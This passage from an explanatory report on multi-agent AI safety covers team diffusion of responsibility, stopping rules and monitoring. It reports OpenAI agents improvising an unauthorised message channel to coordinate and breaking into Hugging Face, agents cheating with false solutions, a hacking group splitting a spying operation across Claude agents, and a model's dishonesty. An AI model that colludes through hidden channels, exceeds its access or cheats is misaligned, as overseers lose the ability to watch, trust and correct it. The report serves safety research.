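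The basic team of Mythos Preview agents had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single Mythos agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a developer couldn't have used tests of a single agent, or even tests of the same team on another task, to predict how safe a team would be.

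The gap seems to come mostly from what social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their assigned parts, and teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients, or fix the omission.

Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard, although the goals conflict and a team that saves money is still following part of its instructions. All the models had fixed weights, so the gap between the single agent and the team comes from how the agents interacted.

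### Would training agents separately be safer?

The same experiments show that agents can behave badly together without having learned to in multi-agent training, so avoiding that training may not prevent the problem. Trivedi and colleagues go further and argue that agents trained against a fixed world are unlikely to cooperate, because they never learn that others will respond to them. In their hypothetical example, rival booking systems reserve extra restaurant tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants then have empty tables, even though every system is working as intended.

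Training agents in isolation can also leave them vulnerable. When Anthropic left business and adversarial training out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the model became easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

But training agents together doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate only where they should. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and in July they collaborated where they weren't supposed to. The objection is a good reason not to ban multi-agent training, but it isn't a reason to skip the tests. It implies that developers should test agents in groups even if the agents have only trained alone.

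### What are many agents worth?

Caution also has a downside if it delays useful systems. The most impressive result so far is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and sent one another almost five million messages. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

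If Noam Brown is right that the multi-agent set-up deserves less than 10% of the credit, then we would lose relatively little by developing multi-agent methods more slowly. But large groups save time. The agents worked for 880,000 hours in total, which would take a single agent about 100 years. If 1,000 agents had been equally productive per hour, they would have needed about 37 days, which is a short wait in mathematics, although it would be long for a company racing its competitors.

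There is also evidence of diminishing returns. Anderson notes that in Anthropic's tests, a coordinated group found about as many security flaws as independent agents when both processed the same amount of text. Anthropic expects specialised, coordinated groups to outperform independent agents in future, but finds coordination much harder when agents depend on one another's work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* says large gains are limited to tasks that split into parts with little shared context. It also argues that most economically relevant tasks can be split this way, which gives companies a strong reason to train agents together.

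Most of this evidence measures the benefit of running many agents, which a developer can often get without training them together. Feng and colleagues' small systems give a rough idea of what joint training adds. Teams trained with their remedy and separate weights scored about 2 to 5 percentage points higher than a single trained agent. The gain for frontier models could be quite different.

### Steps, stopping rules and difficult opponents

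A cautious developer would increase the number of agents, the length of training and the capability of the model one at a time. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell which change had caused a problem. Before each step, the developer would decide which results would stop the run, because people are tempted to explain away a warning once a run has cost millions of dollars.

The choice of measurement matters as much as the threshold. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, a rule based only on test accuracy would have missed the early damage from invalid tasks.

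Agents should also be tested with partners from other training runs. Such tests showed that the two DORA runs in Diplomacy had learned incompatible conventions and that the pricing programs depended on familiar partners. Trivedi and colleagues also call for tests in which the other parties adapt.

An opponent trained only to beat a frozen policy is a harder test of that policy. In Go, training such opponents took a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program they beat, and a developer could set aside a similar share of its computing power for this test. Even if the opponent found no weaknesses, another attacker might.

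### Removing one training environment at a time

A developer could test whether an environment contributes to a bad habit by training two copies of the same saved model, one with that environment and one without it. If only the first copy develops the habit, and repeated runs agree, the environment is probably part of the cause. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 was less informative because the models also differed in other ways.

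This method can miss causes that overlap. Suppose two environments each teach agents to leave messages for one another. Removing only one changes little, so the developer might wrongly conclude that both are harmless. They would need a third run without either environment to find the problem.

Cost is another obstacle. Testing ten environments requires at least eleven runs, so most developers would use short ones. But OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication increased during training, so a short run might end before such behaviour appears.

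### Channels that people can watch

Agents that need to communicate should do so through an official channel that people can read and shut down. This makes monitoring easier, but it doesn't stop agents from improvising another channel, as OpenAI's did.

Monitoring therefore has to cover everything that agents do. OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is promising, but OpenAI made the calculation after studying the incident, so it doesn't show how well the system would detect something unfamiliar. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the amount used by the activity being monitored.

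Monitors have to look at the whole group of agents, not just each agent separately. Anderson argues this from a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude to divide a spying operation into harmless-looking tasks and hand them to other Claude agents. Anderson also recommends that the monitor be a different model, preferably from a different family, because copies of one model may all go wrong in the same situation.

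Someone also has to act on what the monitors find. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, but the leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know how significant the board was.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

In *Aligning AI Teams*, the most reliable remedy was for the project manager to both write a document of safety requirements for the whole system and appoint one coder as safety lead, with permission to edit any part of the program. The table shows the estimated gains over the basic team on the sepsis task, across all five models. The last column shows how much of each gain remains after accounting for whether agents tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

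| Change | Extra cases caught (percentage points) | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Add a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Appoint a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Write a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Appoint a lead and write a document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead seems to work mainly by getting someone to check and repair the whole program. The document works differently, probably by making each coder more cautious. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

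Most of these results come from about 30 runs per combination of model and team. On the recommender task, the lead and document together brought teams to within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after seeing how many patients each program had missed, and those counts could have influenced its labels. On the recommender task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing and repair consistently explained part of the gap.

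A safety lead might also have helped in DeepMind's experiment, where the agents that objected to cheating had no power to remove false solutions. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only cooperative teams of Claude models. If a group has started to pursue a harmful goal, a lead running on the same model might join in.

### What OpenAI paused and changed

OpenAI has adopted several of these measures. Right after the incident, it paused research-cluster runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through tools. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

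On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company trained and tested at a smaller scale. This is close to the staged approach, but OpenAI did not publish the results that would allow the run to start.

OpenAI also now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is setting thresholds for when to contain a problem immediately, correct it during training or fix it before the next run. It has tightened the isolation of its research systems, but a configuration error still gave a research model limited internet access in September.

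OpenAI still plans to expand multi-agent training, with environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and resist manipulation through unverified channels. This directly addresses the way agents followed one another in July. But Anthropic linked dishonesty in Opus 4.7 to its own training in robustness against adversarial agents, and Anderson warns that agents trained to resist others may also become harder to correct. OpenAI would need to test whether its agents still accept instructions from the people in charge.

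Outsiders have limited ways to check these changes. Redwood Research notes that its investigation with METR did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take whatever time they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that there is no assurance companies will take that time.

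OpenAI later promised to slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, but companies can withdraw such promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its models became too powerful to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
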